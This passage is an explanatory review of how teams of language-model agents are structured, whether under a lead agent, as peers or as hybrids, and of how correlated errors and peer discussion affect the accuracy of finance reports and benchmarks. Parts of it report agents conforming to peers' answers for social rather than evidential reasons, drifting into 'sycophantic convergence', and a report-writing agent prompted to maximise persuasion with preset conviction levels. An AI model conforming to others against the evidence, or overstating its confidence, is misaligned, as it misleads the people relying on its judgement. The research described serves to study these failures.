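# Lead Agents, Peer Discussion and Opinion Convergence in Teams of Language Models

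## How teams of language models can be organised, and why independent judgement matters

A multi-agent system is a team of AI agents that work on one task. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, with its own instructions, its own context (the text it works from) and often tools such as web search. Developers use these teams to research questions, check facts, forecast events and write reports. Much of the appeal comes from the old idea behind committees, that several judgements combined should be wrong less often than one.

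Some teams of language models work under a lead agent, which hands out the work, collects the results and writes the final report. In others, the agents discuss the question as equals, and some systems mix the two. The choice affects accuracy and cost. It also affects how many different views reach the final report, because agents that read one another's answers tend to end up with similar ones.

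### Four structures for one job

Suppose a fund wants to know whether a company is a sound investment. Five analyst agents, a₁ to a₅, assess the company and must produce one report. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team partly by its set of permitted messages, C. Let x → y mean "x may send messages to y". The fund has four basic options.

Under independent aggregation the analysts never see each other's work, and a fixed rule R combines their answers:

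C = {aᵢ → R, for i = 1 to 5}

Each analyst sees the question and its own research. R is a calculation, not an agent. If R is a majority vote and three of the five analysts recommend buying, the output is "buy", and the report consists of that verdict and the five assessments.

A leader-and-analyst structure adds a lead agent, L, and every message passes through it:

C = {L → aᵢ and aᵢ → L, for i = 1 to 5}

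L might assign the accounts to a₁ and the competitors to a₂, or ask all five analysts the same question. Each analyst sees L's instructions and its own findings. L sees everything they send back, decides, and writes the report. Researchers also call this structure centralised, vertical, a star or hub-and-spoke, and call L an orchestrator or supervisor. The analysts are less isolated than they appear in the diagram, because a slanted briefing from L can slant all five assessments, and L can pass a₁'s opinion to a₂ over several rounds. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) add in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the lead agent's weaknesses become weaknesses of the whole system, because the other agents generally cannot see the full task.

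In a peer-to-peer structure (decentralised or horizontal, in many papers) there is no L:

C = {aᵢ → aⱼ, for all i ≠ j}

All five agents read and answer each other's messages. That makes ten two-way channels, and a team of ten would have 45 (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Orchestration*). No agent makes the final decision, so the designer has to set a rule for ending the discussion, such as talking until everyone agrees or voting after three rounds.

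A hybrid keeps the lead agent and opens some or all of the channels between analysts:

C = {L → aᵢ and aᵢ → L, for i = 1 to 5} ∪ {some or all aᵢ → aⱼ}

L still decides and writes, but the other agents have already influenced one another's assessments by the time L receives them. L cannot tell how much unless it can also read their discussion. More channels also mean more text to generate and pay for.

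### Who talks, and how the answer forms

These structures combine two design choices that are easy to confuse. C specifies who may talk to whom. The other choice is how to turn several judgements into one output, which Kim and colleagues treat separately as orchestration policy. A peer discussion can end in a vote, an average or a write-up by one agent. A lead agent can count its analysts' verdicts, or it can read their arguments and side with one analyst against four others.

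In the "independent" condition that Kim and colleagues tested, the system joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. A bad score in that condition therefore reflects the performance of concatenation and is no evidence against a majority vote among five separate analysts.

The method a team uses to combine judgements also limits what its answer can be. A vote can only return an answer that at least one agent proposed. Chen (2026) derives a ceiling from this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, a vote among the models can be right on at most a fraction 1 − β. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's pool failed on the same 17, which puts the ceiling at about 95%. An average can be a number that no agent proposed. Synthesis, where an agent turns several judgements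 into one written report, is even less restricted. L can combine a₁'s finding about debt with a₄'s finding about a lawsuit and reach a conclusion that neither analyst drew, but it can also leave out the one dissenting analyst or add a claim that no analyst made.

### What independence buys

The classic argument for asking several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose "sound investment" has a definite right answer, each of the five agents finds it 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that learning that a₁ is wrong says nothing about a₂. The majority is right when three, four or five agents are right:

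10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote can be right 83.7% of the time, and adding more agents moves that figure towards 100%. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the two premises this result needs: each agent does better than a coin toss, and the agents' errors are independent. The second premise usually fails.

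Numerical judgements show the cost of failure most plainly. Let each agent estimate the company's value with variance σ², and let any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of n estimates contains n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n

For five agents at ρ = 0 this is 0.20σ², a fivefold improvement on one agent. At ρ = 0.6 it is 0.68σ², and adding more agents barely helps because the expression never falls below ρσ², here 0.60σ². Dividing n by 1 + (n−1)ρ gives the number of independent agents that would do as well, which is about one and a half for five agents at ρ = 0.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out the same formula for the share of correct votes, with p(1−p) in place of σ² for agents that are right with probability p. The formula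 covers only scatter. If all five agents value every company 10% too high, their average will also be 10% too high, and adding more agents with the same bias won't correct it.

### Shared errors before anyone talks

Preventing agents from communicating does not make their judgements independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government in late 2007 that asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming and prevents them from communicating with each other. The advisers read the same misleadingly healthy bank balance sheets and rely on the same theories, so they still make the same mistake.

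A small calculation shows how this affects Condorcet's result. Suppose three in four companies are easy because the public evidence points the right way, and each agent is right about them 90% of the time. The fourth is misleading, perhaps because its accounts hide a debt, and each agent is right only 10% of the time. Every agent still scores 70% overall. Their errors are independent within each type of company, but across all companies the correlation between any two agents' results is 0.57. A majority of five is now right 74.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if errors were fully independent. Even a majority of five thousand would be right only 75% of the time, because adding voters makes the team more reliable on easy companies but more likely to be wrong on misleading ones.

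When agents share a language model, the model is a powerful common cause of their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. On any single question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around its own average, which was often far from the truth. Combining more samples from the same model removes the scatter but doesn't correct that average. Teams of thirty agents reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single agent.

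Mixing models helps, though less than one might hope. Answers from different models in that study still had an error correlation of 0.591. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gathered 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models and found a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated samples of one model, against roughly 0.6 between open models from different families. (Theirs are latent correlations, which describe the scores that a statistical model places behind each yes or no. They run higher than correlations between the votes themselves, so they do not go straight into the formula above.)

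In three 2026 studies, panels of models used as judges, to grade or label text, provided far fewer independent votes than they had members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that five judges are worth 1.96 independent votes and nine are worth 2.18. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at about 3.5. By one measure in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 judges are worth only about two. The figure depends on the task and on the models in the panel.

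A majority vote can miss the right answer even when at least one model in the team has it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

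### What messages add

Messages are the other source of correlation, because a₂ can repeat a₁'s mistake after reading its verdict. Reid and colleagues list the two problems as separate failure modes, "monoculture collapse", when agents on similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", when agents reinforce each other's errors. Using different models eases monoculture collapse but does not by itself reduce conformity bias.

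Fortuna and Bertalanič also let their agents communicate. Teams of five copies of one model answered three times, reading the other agents' answers before the second and third rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, while the error that the copies shared changed by less than 1%. In a second set of runs, some agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their spread grew, and their accuracy improved at least as much as that of agents who saw the others' answers. So the other agents' answers produced the agreement, and the chance to revise seems to have produced the small gain in accuracy. The models were small and had extended reasoning switched off. A software fault also garbled some of the numbers that agents saw, but the result held when the affected teams were excluded.

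Describing such results requires three terms. *Convergence* is a fall in the differences between agents' stated views over time, whatever its cause. *Conformity* is moving to another's view because others hold it, not because of the evidence they give. *Correction* is moving from a wrong answer to a right one after meeting an argument or new evidence. For example, a₂ conforms if it drops its "buy" because the other four answer "don't buy". If "buy" was wrong and a₂ drops it because a₃ has shown that the company booked the same revenue twice, the change is a correction. The team converges in both cases, and the final votes are identical.

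Telling conformity apart from correction takes a controlled experiment. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five agents running on GPT-4o and kept the questions on which the agents disagreed. Asking an agent to reconsider, without any input from the others, changed 37% of answers, so counting every changed answer badly overstates the influence of peers. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same at this step, 960 switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' answers without their reasons. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Because the agents saw no arguments, even the 349 switches to a right answer look more like conformity that happened to help than like correction.

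Conformity can be reasonable, since four contrary answers are some evidence that one's own is wrong. Social psychologists call following others for that reason informational conformity, and going along to avoid conflict or win acceptance normative conformity. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that other members favoured the other. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was anonymous, although the names added no information about the fruit.

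### Agreement as evidence, and when to talk anyway

The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on how the agents came to agree. Five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, are unanimous on 17% of companies and right on 98.6% of those. With the mix of easy and misleading companies described earlier, they are unanimous on 59% of companies and right on 75% of those. If four agents just copy the first, they are always unanimous and right 70% of the time. Agreement reached before any discussion can still come from a shared blind spot, but not from copying. Agreement reached afterwards can come from a shared blind spot, copying or a good argument, and the final report alone will not show which. If the team records each agent's answer before the first message, readers can at least check whether the agents already agreed.

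Discussion can still be worthwhile if its benefits outweigh the loss of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it can raise each judge's competence and make difficult problems easier. The five-agent example shows roughly how large the gain must be. If discussion leaves all five agents with the same answer, they count as one agent, and that answer must be right more than 83.7% of the time to beat a vote of independent agents. To beat a vote of agents with shared blind spots, it must be right more than 74.6% of the time.

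Discussion can improve on a vote by exposing mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that an agent that has found a correct step can present it in a form its peers can verify. Voting alone doesn't allow this. Discussion also lets agents share facts that only one of them has. If only a₄ has read the loan agreement that makes the company a bad bet, four votes to buy will outweigh its vote unless it can tell the others or L what it read. Psychologists call the hardest tasks of this kind hidden profiles. Five copies of one model reading the same annual report have little independence to lose by talking, but they also have few facts to give each other.

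## Investment reports written by a leader with analysts, by a group chat, and by a mix of both

*Enhancing Investment Analysis* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an early direct comparison of three team structures on the same material. The study gave the 2023 annual report of each of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index to three agents, all copies of one model, which worked as a group chat, as a lead agent with two analysts, or as a mix of both. Every agent ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design still matters because few later studies of financial reports vary the team structure.

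Each team had three tasks: assessing a company's fundamentals (its profitability, cash flow and general financial health), investors' sentiment about it, and its risks. In all three, agents could search the annual report with queries they wrote themselves. They could also use financial databases and share prices for fundamentals, and company news and Reddit posts for sentiment. They had no extra tools for risk, a choice that Han and colleagues say made the task harder.

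### How the three teams worked

In the group chat, the agents are peers who speak in a fixed rotation, and any of them can end the conversation and report to the user. Without instructions to collaborate, agents often skipped the discussion. In teams of two, one would do most of the work and answer without consulting the other. Han and colleagues therefore told the agents to ask for advice before concluding, inspect each other's analysis, and reach a consensus. They used similar instructions for the group of three.

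In the leader-and-analyst structure, the lead agent starts with a description of its two analysts and their roles. It summarises the state of the project and ends its message with a detailed order to one named analyst. The software detects the name and opens a private "nested chat" between the lead agent and that analyst, which the other analyst cannot see. When the chat ends, only the analyst's last message goes back into the main conversation. The lead agent checks the work, then issues another order or closes the project. It may give only one order at a time, so the analysts work in sequence, but it can pass one analyst's findings to the other.

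The hybrid uses the open rotation again, so every agent reads everything. Two lines in the lead agent's instructions require it to assign tasks, give advice, and provide the final analysis itself. The analysts must report their findings to the lead agent, ask for its advice, and get its permission before finishing.

### The scores

GPT-4 also graded the reports. Han and colleagues gave it a criterion for each task and asked for a score from 1 to 5. For the risk task, the criterion was whether the report identified enough potential risks and made effective suggestions. Han and colleagues also tested single agents and pairs, and the averages below include their scores.

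| Structure | Fundamentals | Sentiment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4.70 | 3.93 | 3.57 |
| Two agents in discussion | 4.17 | 3.90 | 3.77 |
| Three agents, group chat | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.83 |
| Lead agent with two analysts | 3.20 | 3.43 | 4.23 |
| Hybrid | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.72 |

The lead agent's team ranked first on risk but last on the other two tasks, fundamentals and sentiment. It scored 0.83 points below the hybrid team on fundamentals, a larger gap than its lead on risk. A single agent beat every team on both fundamentals and sentiment.

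Han and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of work involved. They say that analysing fundamentals and sentiment mostly means collecting and summarising information, and that agents that read each other's messages can fill gaps and catch errors. In their example, from the sentiment report on Honeywell, one analyst finished its analysis and asked the others for "insights and any additional perspectives" before finalising the report. Another suggested considering industry trends and economic factors that might affect how investors saw the company. The advice is sensible, but the published excerpt contains no facts about Honeywell, and single agents scored slightly higher on sentiment without it.

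They argue that risk analysis depends more on judgement. Analysts who work apart can approach a company from different angles, and the lead agent can weigh what they find. If the analysts talk, their opinions may converge, and the lead agent then bases its decision on biased information. They make the same argument about the hybrid, where talk between the two analysts "can complicate the leader's decision-making process" and may harm the report.

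In the IBM report written under the lead agent, for example, one analyst reviewed revenue, margins, debt and competition and rated IBM's risk 7 out of 10. The other built a weighted scoring model and got 6.35. The lead agent examined the model's factors and weights, then recommended lowering the score from 7 to about 6.35.

### Did keeping the analysts apart improve the risk reports?

The results only weakly support that explanation. The study covered 30 companies and one model, and Han and colleagues report no repeat runs, no spread of scores and no significance tests. If each report received one score, and scores vary by about 0.8 points from company to company, the standard error of a difference between two structures is about 0.2. The 0.8 figure is only a guess, but under it the lead agent's 0.40-point advantage over the group chat on risk is borderline, and its 0.51-point advantage over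 the hybrid is somewhat firmer. The 0.11-point gap between the group chat and the hybrid could easily be noise.

A bigger problem is that the lead agents in the leader-and-analyst structure and the hybrid had different prompts, so comparing the two structures doesn't isolate the effect of letting analysts talk to each other. The lead agent with private chats had to summarise progress at every turn, write detailed orders and check each result before moving on. The hybrid's lead agent had only two lines of instructions. A team that works in stages and checks each stage may well list more risks, whether or not its analysts can read each other's messages. A fair test would give both lead agents the same long prompt and change only who sees the private chats.

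The comparison between tasks has a similar flaw. Han and colleagues treat risk as the complex task and the other two as simpler, but risk was also the only task without extra tools. The lead agent's team may have done well on risk because the task needed judgement, or because there was less outside material to collect and share.

GPT-4's scores add uncertainty because it also wrote the reports. The risk criterion measures whether a report covers enough risks, but not whether those risks are real or whether the report preserves disagreements between analysts. A report could score 5 for risk even if the lead agent dropped one analyst's view entirely.

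Han and colleagues also did not measure convergence. They read the agents' conversations and inferred that talk may lead to it. They could have measured it fairly easily by asking each analyst for a risk score before and after it read the others' messages, then checking whether the gap between the scores shrank. In the group chat, a smaller gap would still be hard to interpret because the agents had instructions to reach a consensus. The IBM example also provides little evidence about convergence. The two analysts who never spoke to each other were only 0.65 points apart on a ten-point scale, and they may have used different methods because the lead agent gave them different orders.

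The convergence explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment showed only that one way of prompting a lead agent produced reports that GPT-4 rated higher on the risk task and lower on the other two.

### The combined system

The paper's best-known numbers come from a different exercise, in which Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 the three analyses of each company and had it predict the share price one week later and recommend whether to buy. They also assembled an "ensemble" from the structure they considered best for each task, using a single agent for fundamentals and sentiment and the lead agent's team for risk. The ensemble's predicted prices were off by 2.35% on average, and 66.7% of its buy-or-not decisions were correct.

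The ensemble was right on 20 of the 30 companies. Single agents, pairs and the group chat were each right on 19, and the hybrid on 17. Using the lead agent's team for all three tasks got 15 right, with an average price error of 4.75%. Pairs had an average price error of 2.24%, smaller than the ensemble's. Coin flips would get 20 or more right about one time in twenty, and the ensemble was the best of six configurations. Han and colleagues also chose its parts using scores from the same 30 companies, so it was not tested on new cases.

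The price error needs a baseline too. A share with an annual volatility of 22% moves by about 2.4% in an average week, so a forecast of no change might have been about as accurate.

The ensemble differs from the all-single-agent system only in who wrote the risk analysis, so comparing the two gives some evidence about structure. Having the lead agent's team write it raised the risk score from 3.57 to 4.23, but changed the outcome by one company and reduced the price error by 0.08 percentage points. Either the better risk reports contained little that helps predict a price one week ahead, or the higher scores reflected something other than better analysis.

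### Debate after the recommendation

Later work on systems for financial reports tends to add roles without testing the team structure separately. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) makes the same criticism of financial agents in general, that many are broad trading systems rather than controlled tests of whether reasoning in a team helps.

In *FinDebate*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes reports from earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives present results and answer investors' questions. Five analyst agents work in parallel on earnings, market direction, sentiment, valuation and risk. A synthesis agent turns their work into a draft with recommendations for the next day, week and month. In the unusual debate that follows, a "Trust" agent strengthens the draft's evidence, a "Skeptic" agent adds risks and ways to hedge them, and a "Leader"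 agent writes the final version.

None of the three may change a recommendation. If a final check finds that the core of the draft has changed, the system returns the original. Cai and colleagues wanted to stop reports from drifting off their thesis during revision, which is a real problem in long documents. As a result, the debate cannot correct a wrong recommendation. A sceptic that finds a fatal flaw in the case for buying can only add it to the risk section of a report that still recommends buying. The Leader is also instructed to maximise persuasive power, and the synthesis prompt specifies conviction levels of 70–80% for every company, so those percentages are not a reliable measure of how strongly the evidence supports the recommendation.

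Removing the debate lowered the quality scores by 0.17 to 0.29 points on a four-point scale, depending on which of five language models ran the system. GPT-4o gave those scores to a sample of 15 reports. Since the recommendations were already fixed, the debate must have improved the writing, evidence and coverage of risks. Cai and colleagues also compared one round of debate with two, but they did not test letting the five analysts talk to each other or running the system without a lead agent.

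### The Earnings2Insights entries

*Earnings2Insights* (Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition with twelve entries, including FinDebate. Each team wrote reports on 64 earnings calls. Crowdworkers read the reports and decided whether to buy, sell or stay neutral, and the organisers checked the buy and sell decisions against how the shares moved over a day, a week and a month. This is a much better test than asking a model to grade the reports, although it measures the agents' judgement only indirectly, through the readers' decisions.

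Readers of FinDebate's reports were right most often, 58.1% of the time. *Meta Prompting for Analyst Report Generation* (Chatwal, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) used one small Llama model to play several analysts in turn, and readers of its reports were right 57.9% of the time. Three people read each report, which gives 192 readings per team. Even if every reading were independent and none were neutral, the standard error for one time horizon would be about 3.6 percentage points. The 0.2-point gap is therefore too small to show that FinDebate's structure worked better than a small model with several roles.

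The competition also casts doubt on the kind of marking Han and colleagues used. GPT-4.1 gave its highest average rating to the system in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Investment Guidance* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), but readers of that system's reports were right 51.5% of the time. It gave its lowest average rating to Chatwal and colleagues' reports, which led readers to the second-best decisions.

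Most entries provide little evidence about the effect of structure. In Tan and colleagues' system, a writer revises its draft after comments from an analyst, a psychologist and an editor, until a "client" agent accepts it. They tested no other arrangement. Rallabandi, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *Jetsons at the FinNLP-2025*, built two single-agent and two multi-agent systems, but they had a Claude model pick the best report for each call and submitted the winners, so their score of 57.1% doesn't measure any single design. Satapathy, Liew and colleagues (2025), in *From Earnings Calls to Investment Reports*, conclude that collaboration improves reports but give no single-agent score for comparison. They give their accuracy as 58.1% in some places and 52.2% in others. The official table lists 52.2% for their system and 58.1% for FinDebate.

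The exception is Sadhu, Patra and Basu (2025), in *Structured Adversarial Synthesis*. Three specialist agents prepare a briefing from the call and market data. A "Bull" agent argues for the company and a "Bear" against it, a devil's advocate questions both, and each side replies and closes. A judge names a winner, another agent looks for the biggest remaining flaw in the winning case, and a lead analyst writes the report. Sadhu and colleagues compared simpler versions by having GPT-4o choose between pairs of reports on the same 64 calls:

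- Specialists plus a lead analyst beat a single agent 46 to 18.
- The full debate system beat specialists plus a lead analyst 44 to 20.
- The full system beat a version with a single, unmoderated exchange between Bull and Bear 39 to 25.

The last margin is weak evidence, since two equally good systems would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in ten. The other two are harder to attribute to chance. The full system also has a judge and a critic of the winning case, so the 44–20 result can't be attributed to the debate alone. A lead analyst writes every version, so the results don't show how a group without one would do. Human readers saw only the full system's reports and were right 53.7% of the time.

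Giving Bull and Bear fixed sides is one way to stop them converging. Much of the disagreement still disappears at the end, because the lead analyst is prompted to adopt the winning argument as its own, and the losing side remains mainly in the critic's one objection. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026) points to a related weakness in both FinDebate and this system. The agents debate the report as a whole, so a reader cannot tell which of its claims they disputed.

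### A committee that must disagree or add evidence

*FinCom* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest 2026 successor to Han and colleagues' experiment. A lead agent supervises specialists in research, quantitative analysis and risk, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one version, the specialists work separately. In the "committee" version, they work in sequence, and each reads the reasoning of those before it. A third version adds a "disagree-or-commit" rule, under which an agent must either identify a problem in the previous agent's reasoning or endorse that reasoning and add at least one new supporting fact.

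| Version | Research | Quantitative | Risk | Finance Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 42.9% | 92.9% | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| Committee | 46.4% | 88.9% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
| Committee with the rule | 54.2% | 96.3% | 90.5% | 58.7% |

The risk column looks like a better-controlled version of the 2024 result. Letting specialists read earlier reasoning lowered the score by 11.5 percentage points, and forcing them to engage with it raised the score well above both alternatives. But Yang and colleagues wrote these tasks themselves, and each category has only 30, so 11.5 points is three or four tasks. The order changed on 50 questions from the Finance Agent benchmark, which Kim and colleagues also used to compare structures. There, the plain committee did best and separate specialists did worst.

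The rule may have succeeded on risk because it reduces conformity, as Yang and colleagues intended, or because it makes agents add facts. The grading model awards a point when an answer contains all the information in a reference answer without contradicting itself, so fuller answers would score better even if the agents conformed just as much. Counting how often specialists changed their conclusions would help separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues report only the scores.

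### Convergence in numbers

Researchers have measured convergence in investment teams that choose portfolios rather than write reports. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten agents propose share portfolios and revise them over several rounds after reading each other's answers. With the model's randomness set low, an initial tilt towards US shares became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Higher randomness made this less likely.

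In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), specialist agents proposed portfolios, criticised each other's and revised their own. In a five-round debate among four agents, the proposed share of cash ranged from 10% to 50% at the start and from 55% to 61% at the end. The portfolios became much more alike at the first revision, before the system's controls on the tone of the debate could have much effect.

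Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence and attribute it to conformity. But conformity does not seem to fully explain the cash figures. Every agent ended above the highest starting figure, which could not have happened if they had only copied one another or met in the middle. Something in the exchange pushed them all towards caution. Elsewhere, the paper suggests a likely reason, which is that arguments for holding cash are hard to fault even when they do not lead to the best returns.

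Huang and colleagues also found that, with one set of prompts, adding a round of criticism and a final judge to three agents made the portfolios less volatile than a plain average of the agents' proposals, partly because they held more cash, but returns tended to fall. In a two-agent version, a strict limit on how far an agent could change its portfolio during revision raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14 across 35 market scenarios (p = 0.028). Gentler prompts to preserve disagreement had no measurable effect. With a third agent, the improvement from the strict limit shrank to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

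## Five structures compared on the same tasks

Han and colleagues changed the lead agent's prompt along with the team's structure, so their scores combine the two effects. Kim and colleagues tried to change only the structure. The figures below come from the revised version of their study, which covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, up from 180 on four in the first version. Each configuration uses a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. The main models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

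Finance Agent has 50 research questions of the kind a junior financial analyst gets. BrowseComp-Plus requires agents to combine facts from several websites. WorkBench covers office tasks such as email and scheduling, SWE-bench Verified covers real software bugs, Terminal-Bench covers command-line work, and PlanCraft covers crafting objects in Minecraft.

### What each team did

Kim and colleagues gave every structure the same tools and task instructions and did not tune the prompts to particular models. The single agent worked for up to ten steps. In the independent condition, three agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs end to end. In the leader-and-analyst structure, a lead agent split the task among three analysts, checked their results and gave new instructions, for up to five rounds. In the peer-to-peer structure, three agents debated for three rounds and settled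 on an answer by consensus. The hybrid kept the lead agent's rounds and added limited discussion between analysts.

A team can beat a single agent just by doing more work, so Kim and colleagues tried to equalise computation. They gave each team member fewer steps and the single agent more, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per trial for every structure. Other figures in the study seem inconsistent with equal computation. At three steps per agent per round, the peers could take 27 steps and the lead agent's analysts 45, compared with ten for the single agent. Teams under a lead agent also had nearly the same success rate as single agents but 3.1 times fewer successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

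The teams therefore probably had more computation. This makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

### The results

The table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's change relative to it. A change of +80.8% on finance, for example, means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Leader-and-analyst | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
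| Finance | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
| Workplace | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −14.5% |
| Planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than using a team.

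Kim and colleagues attribute the finance gains to how the work divides. One analyst can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn and often stops before searching widely enough.

I find the independent column more telling than the lead agent's famous 80.8%.

Increasing 34.9% by 57% gives about 54.8%, so three agents that never exchanged a message achieved roughly 70% of the lead agent's improvement. Teams with a lead agent beat teams of peers by 2.2 percentage points, about one question in 50 for each model. The finance result is good evidence that three research agents find more than one agent does, but weak evidence on whether they should report to a lead agent or talk to each other.

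Planning shows the opposite. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The lead agent divided this work among three analysts, but only the third did anything necessary. The first looked up the recipe, which was instant, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

The software and terminal results are much noisier, because each model attempted only 20 tasks on each benchmark. The typical margin of error for one model and structure is about 20 percentage points either way. On Terminal-Bench, more than half of the average drop with a lead agent came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell from 45% to 10%. Kim and colleagues count eight models on these two benchmarks, but their detailed results and averages include nine.

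### Separate analysts without a judge

The independent condition did badly on four of the six benchmarks, but it is a poor test of independent judgement because the agents' answers were joined end to end, with no vote or comparison. Three web answers joined this way may contain the right answer beside two wrong ones, and three sequences of Minecraft moves do not form a single plan.

The leader-and-analyst condition does not fill the gap either. Its lead agent divides the task and sends further orders, so each analyst may judge only part of the question. A fund that wants five separate opinions on a company, followed by a decision from a capable lead agent, would need another condition in which the analysts answer the same question without contact, and the lead agent reads all their answers once and writes the report.

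A small web research experiment by Kim and colleagues bears on how capable that lead agent must be. They mixed strong and weak models from the same family. In all three families, strong analysts under a weak lead agent scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than weak analysts under a strong one. Each gap is small for 100 questions, but the direction was consistent. When a task consists mostly of finding facts, a good lead agent apparently cannot make up for analysts who fail to find them.

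Finance Agent comes closest to testing how well a system synthesizes judgements, because an analyst must combine findings from several sources into one answer. BrowseComp-Plus resembles the evidence-gathering that comes before a judgement. The other four benchmarks reward correct actions, such as producing a working patch, making the right tool calls or crafting an object. Even the finance questions have expert scoring guides, so they cannot show whether a report on a contested question keeps a minority view. The 2024 investment study did ask for open-ended assessments, but its design was much weaker.

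In successful runs, a median of 2.3% of the text in the agents' reasoning contradicted another agent's, compared with 8.1% in failed runs. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the messages led agents to consistent and correct partial answers. But easy questions would also produce both agreement and success.

### What coordination costs

The study's overhead figures compare the number of reasoning turns a team takes, T, with the number a single agent takes:

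overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single

Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and teams under a lead agent averaged 27.7, an overhead of (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. Overhead was 58% for independent agents, 263% for peers and 515% for the hybrid. Google's summary describes overhead as a count of messages between agents, but the published percentages exactly match those calculated from turn counts.

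Teams of peers and teams under a lead agent took about the same number of turns. The hybrid took over six times as many turns as a single agent and did not clearly beat the teams that took fewer turns on any benchmark. It also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% under a lead agent. Its workplace score is uncertain because Kim and colleagues report a drop of 1.2% in one passage, which implies a success rate of about 62%, but a success rate of 21% in another.

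The paper also fits a curve to the number of turns, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, which projects about 157 turns for a team of ten. The curve is fitted to averages for whole structures, so it mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of changing how they communicate. In direct tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with a lead agent gained little beyond five.

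In other studies, token use depended heavily on the implementation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, and coordination raised the figure beyond that. Total use kept rising, however, and tokens per agent doesn't measure quality. Teams usually use more tokens than a single agent, but in *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used roughly four times as many as the team because every call included the instructions for all the roles. The team scored slightly higher than the single agent with GPT-4.1 (66.1% against 65.5%) and lower with the reasoning model o4-mini (90.4% against 93.2%).

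For factory control, *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) found that peer-to-peer agents used the fewest tokens. They handled faults within one machine module well but struggled when a fault crossed the boundaries between agents, because no agent could replan the whole process.

### Why 17.2 is not an error rate

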